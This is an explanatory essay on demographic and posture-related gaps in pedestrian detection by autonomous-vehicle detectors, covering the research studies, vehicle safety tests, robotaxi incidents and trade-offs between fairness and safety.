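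The miss rate is the false negative rate, the share of pedestrians without a matching box. It depends heavily on the minimum confidence the developer requires. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) reports that YOLOv12-X, a recent detector, missed 5.5% of pedestrians with no minimum and 51% with a minimum of 0.75. With a low minimum, a detector finds more people, but the car is also more likely to brake for shadows. Researchers can't compare false alarms between groups, because a false alarm involves no pedestrian who could be assigned to a group.

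### Skin tone

In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern tested eight detectors on photographs taken from cars in New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. They divided pedestrians into lighter and darker skin tones using the Fitzpatrick scale, which describes how easily skin burns. Labels for small figures were inconsistent, so they kept only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels. This left 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people in the test images.

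Average precision rises when a detector finds more people and falls when it draws boxes that match nobody. When a drawn box needed an overlap of at least 0.5 with the correct box to count as a match, average precision was 92.0% for lighter-skinned people and 91.4% for darker-skinned people. When the required overlap was 0.75, it was 67.1% for lighter-skinned people and 55.9% for darker-skinned people. The detectors apparently found both groups about equally well but placed the boxes less accurately around darker-skinned people. A car can still brake when a box is badly placed, but it may misjudge where the person is.

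The gap remained when Wilson and colleagues left out partly hidden people, and when they used only daytime images. It reversed at night, but the night images included only 15 darker-skinned people. The researchers warned that the whole sample was small, and calculated that confirming a 5-point gap would take about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people.

Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Blind Spots*, tested eight newer detectors on 8,311 street images from four data sets. Miss rates for lighter- and darker-skinned people differed by only 0.44 percentage points. An earlier version of the study had reported that the detectors missed darker-skinned people 7.5 points more often. That result came mostly from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, which each reportedly missed exactly 38.78% of darker-skinned people. In the later version, neither missed more than about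 5% of them at any level of image contrast. A change this large suggests a mistake in the earlier analysis, so the 7.5-point figure is best ignored. The later result isn't fully independent of the 2019 study, because it uses skin-tone labels from the same collection of photographs.

Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024), in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, found that even the direction of the gap depended on which images they included. They tested one detector on a public collection of 32,000 photographs and on artificially darkened copies. It generally found lighter-skinned people more often, but when they kept only images in which everyone had the same skin tone, it did better on darker-skinned people by most measures. Crowding, backgrounds and lighting can differ between such sets of photographs, and any of these could produce a gap unrelated to skin tone. Together, the studies don't establish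 that detectors miss darker-skinned people more often, but they are too limited to rule it out.

### Children, and women at night

The evidence on children is much more consistent. Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, examined 33 older detection methods on a standard set of street photographs. The 24 best methods all missed children more often than adults, by a factor of 1.4 on average. However, only about 40 of the 589 people in the test were children, and Brandão was the only person who labelled age and gender.

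Li and colleagues used test images containing 591 children and 19,524 adults, and two people labelled each image independently. The eight detectors they tested missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults on average, and every detector missed children more often. The gap was 22 points by day and 25 at night. It barely changed when the researchers tested on a random fifth of the adults, so the much larger number of adults in the test images did not cause it. This check does not show whether a shortage of children in the training images did.

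Rain raised miss rates for everyone. Three detectors no longer showed a statistically significant age gap in rain, which Li and colleagues interpret as a possible reduction in bias. A simpler explanation is that the test had very few children in rainy images. The average age gap in rain was still about 21 percentage points, and every miss rate for children in rain is a multiple of 5%, as it would be if there were only 20 of them.

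Overall, the detectors' miss rates for men and women differed by only 1.2 percentage points, but at night they missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men. The study doesn't establish why, but differences in clothing or height could explain the gap.

### Whether the gap is about age or size

Li and colleagues attribute the age gap to size, because children's bounding boxes and the boxes that detectors miss both tend to be small. But they did not compare children with adults of the same height in the image. Brandão included only people fairly close to the camera, which removes part of the size difference, and still found a gap.

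A hypothetical example shows how height in the image could explain all or part of a gap in miss rates between children and adults. Suppose a detector misses 40% of people less than 80 pixels tall and 10% of taller people, whatever their age. If 70% of children and 20% of adults are below 80 pixels, it will miss 31% of children and 16% of adults. The 15-point gap would disappear if children were compared with adults of the same height in the image. Now suppose the detector misses 50% of the smaller children and 20% of the taller ones, with the adult figures unchanged. It would miss 41% of children overall, and 10 points of the 25-point gap would remain after comparing children and adults of the same image height.

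The developer needs to know whether the detector misses children more often only because they are smaller. If so, sharper cameras or better detection of small figures would close the gap. If not, the developer should also look for something specific to children, such as running or bending down, that the training images rarely show.

For safety, however, controlling for height can hide the problem. A person's height in the image is approximately

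$$h = \frac{fH}{d},$$

where H is their real height, d is their distance from the camera and f depends on the camera. With f = 1,000 pixels, an adult 1.7 metres tall is 50 pixels tall in the image at 34 metres, while a child of 1.1 metres reaches 50 pixels only at 22 metres. Suppose the detector finds everyone who is at least 50 pixels tall. Comparing people of equal height in the image would show no gap at all.

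A car with this detector, travelling at 60 km/h, would need about 28 metres to stop if it started to brake half a second after detecting someone and slowed by 7 metres per second every second. It would stop before reaching the adult but hit the child at about 33 km/h. Safety comparisons should therefore be between people at the same distance, because a detection gap caused entirely by size still puts children at greater risk.

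Pathiraja and colleagues also used a driving simulator, which let them control distance better than photographs allow. Of the characteristics they tested in the simulator, only small body size clearly made detection worse. The difference in the detector's confidence between small and large bodies disappeared for pedestrians close to the car. This is partly reassuring, since a miss at close range leaves the least time to react, but at higher speeds a car has to detect people from further away. The simulator offered few pedestrian models, and the researchers used only three for each body size.

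### Posture and hidden legs

Size does not explain every gap. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in images from 31 European cities, classifying posture automatically from the positions of people's joints. At a minimum confidence of 0.25, the miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people whose legs were straight and close together than for people with bent or spread legs, and 4.9 points higher for people with straight elbows than for people with a bent one. The miss rate for people seen from the side, who are often crossing the road, was 3.0 points higher than for people facing the camera and 6.3 points higher than for people seen from behind.

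Hiding part of the body had a larger effect. Hiding the hips, knees or ankles raised the miss rate by an average of 21 percentage points, compared with 12 for the upper body and 5 for the head. A parked car that hides a pedestrian's legs may therefore make the person harder to detect.

The researchers repeated the posture tests on people more than 110 pixels tall. No gap changed direction or changed by more than 1.5 points, so small figures did not cause the gaps. The study did not record age, so these posture results can't settle the question about children. Posture could still cause gaps between groups. For example, older people who take shorter steps might more often have their legs close together.

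### From single images to cars on the road

These studies tested research detectors on one image at a time. A car photographs the same person repeatedly as it approaches, but misses are likely to repeat because successive images show the person in much the same clothes, light and posture. If misses were independent, a detector that missed 44% of children would miss a particular child in ten images in a row only about once in 3,700 times. A car may also use lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Brandão notes that lidar data may also represent some people poorly. Lidar doesn't depend on visible contrast, but a small body reflects fewer pulses.

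Tests of whole cars avoid some of these limitations, and one found the age gap in production cars too. In 2019 the American Automobile Association (AAA) tested cars with automatic emergency braking in daylight at 20 mph. The cars hit an adult dummy 60% of the time and a child-sized one 89% of the time, according to The Verge Today's *AAA study automatic emergency braking pedestrian detection* (2019).

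Braking systems have improved since then. AAA (2025) reports that cars from the 2024 and 2025 model years avoided 60% of night-time collisions in tests at 25 mph, compared with none in 2019. The new tests used only an adult dummy, so they don't show whether the gap for children has narrowed.

Clothing can matter even more than size. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, tested three 2023 car models at night with an adult dummy. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (IIHS, 2025) reports that a Honda CR-V and a Mazda CX-5 did not slow when the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs, like those on road workers' clothing. A Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in every run but one. This fault would most affect road and emergency workers, who wear such clothing for protection. IIHS also found that automatic braking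 reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads, where a difference in detection would be especially dangerous.

Less is publicly known about driverless taxis. In November 2023 The Intercept obtained internal documents from Cruise, then General Motors' driverless car division. The Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children* says the documents show that the company knew its cars had trouble detecting children. In one test, a car recognised a child-sized dummy but still hit it at 28 mph, so better detection alone would not have prevented the collision.

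According to Newsio's *Cruise robotaxis in crisis* (2023), Cruise replied that its cars had never hit a child on the road. It said it had estimated the risk at one potential collision every 300 million miles and had since reduced it. Confirming such a low rate from crash records alone would take about 900 million miles without a collision. 404 Media's *Feds Have No Idea How Many Times Cruise Driverless Cars Hit Pedestrians* reports that the federal regulator also had no good way to count the company's incidents with pedestrians.

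In January 2026 a Waymo driverless car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and the regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation (Awan, 2026, *NHTSA opens investigation after Waymo self-driving vehicle strikes child*). One collision can't show whether Waymo's cars are worse at avoiding children than adults. That comparison requires the age of each pedestrian hit and an estimate of how many children and adults the cars encountered.

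### Remedies, and equality that helps nobody

Developers could collect more images of children, though Brandão points out that privacy concerns and laws against photographing children may get in the way. They can also give more weight to the images they already have, as with the rebalanced X-ray data. When Wilson and colleagues tripled the weight given to darker-skinned people in training, average precision under the strict standard rose from 53.5% to 58.3% for them and from 59.8% to 63.4% for lighter-skinned people, leaving a gap of about 5 points.

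Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that further training on pedestrian images reduced one detector's gaps for leg and elbow position. But at a minimum confidence of 0.25, the gap between people seen from the side and from behind grew from 3.7 to 7.9 points, and the overall miss rate rose from 19.8% to 22.9%. Li and colleagues suggest brightening dark images before the detector processes them. Their evidence is a comparison of daytime and nighttime photographs, and brightening a nighttime photograph can't restore detail the camera never recorded. A thermal camera or lidar could add information, but none of these studies measured how much either would narrow the gaps.

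Choosing a better detector may help more, as long as the developer doesn't choose by the size of the gap. The table shows five of the detectors that Li and colleagues tested. The figures for adults come from a random 80% of the adults.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.9 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 21.5 |
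| YOLOX | 12.7% | 42.5% | 29.8 |
| CSP | 37.5% | 50.4% | 12.9 |
| PRNet | 44.4% | 61.3% | 16.9 |

CSP has the smallest gap between children and adults, but it misses almost twice as many children and seven times as many adults as Faster R-CNN does. In the simulator, fog also narrowed the gap between body sizes, because the detector got worse for everyone. The largest difference in detection fell from 9.5 points in clear weather to 5.0 in the thickest fog.

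A developer could give Faster R-CNN equal miss rates by making it ignore about a fifth of adults at random. This would satisfy the fairness measure but endanger adults without protecting any children, which philosophers call levelling down. Unlike rejecting a job applicant, ignoring a pedestrian doesn't free a place for someone else. Brandão makes a related point about the most accurate detector in the 2019 test, which had a very large age gap but still found more children than the second most accurate one.

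The choice is harder when detecting more people in one group means missing more in another. Suppose retraining Faster R-CNN lowered its miss rate for children from 26% to 20% but raised the rate for adults from 5% to 7%. Among 10,000 pedestrians, of whom 300 are children, as in Li and colleagues' data, the detector would find 18 more children and miss 194 more adults. Brandão argues that many ethical theories would support extra protection for children, but even someone who agreed might hesitate to accept missing almost 11 more adults for each extra child found.

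Changing how the car drives could avoid that choice. The Cruise documents suggested that the company's cars might need to tell children from adults so that they could take extra care around children. Few people would object to this use of age, but it can't help a child the car hasn't detected. Driving more slowly near schools would help that child too, because the car would need less distance to stop.
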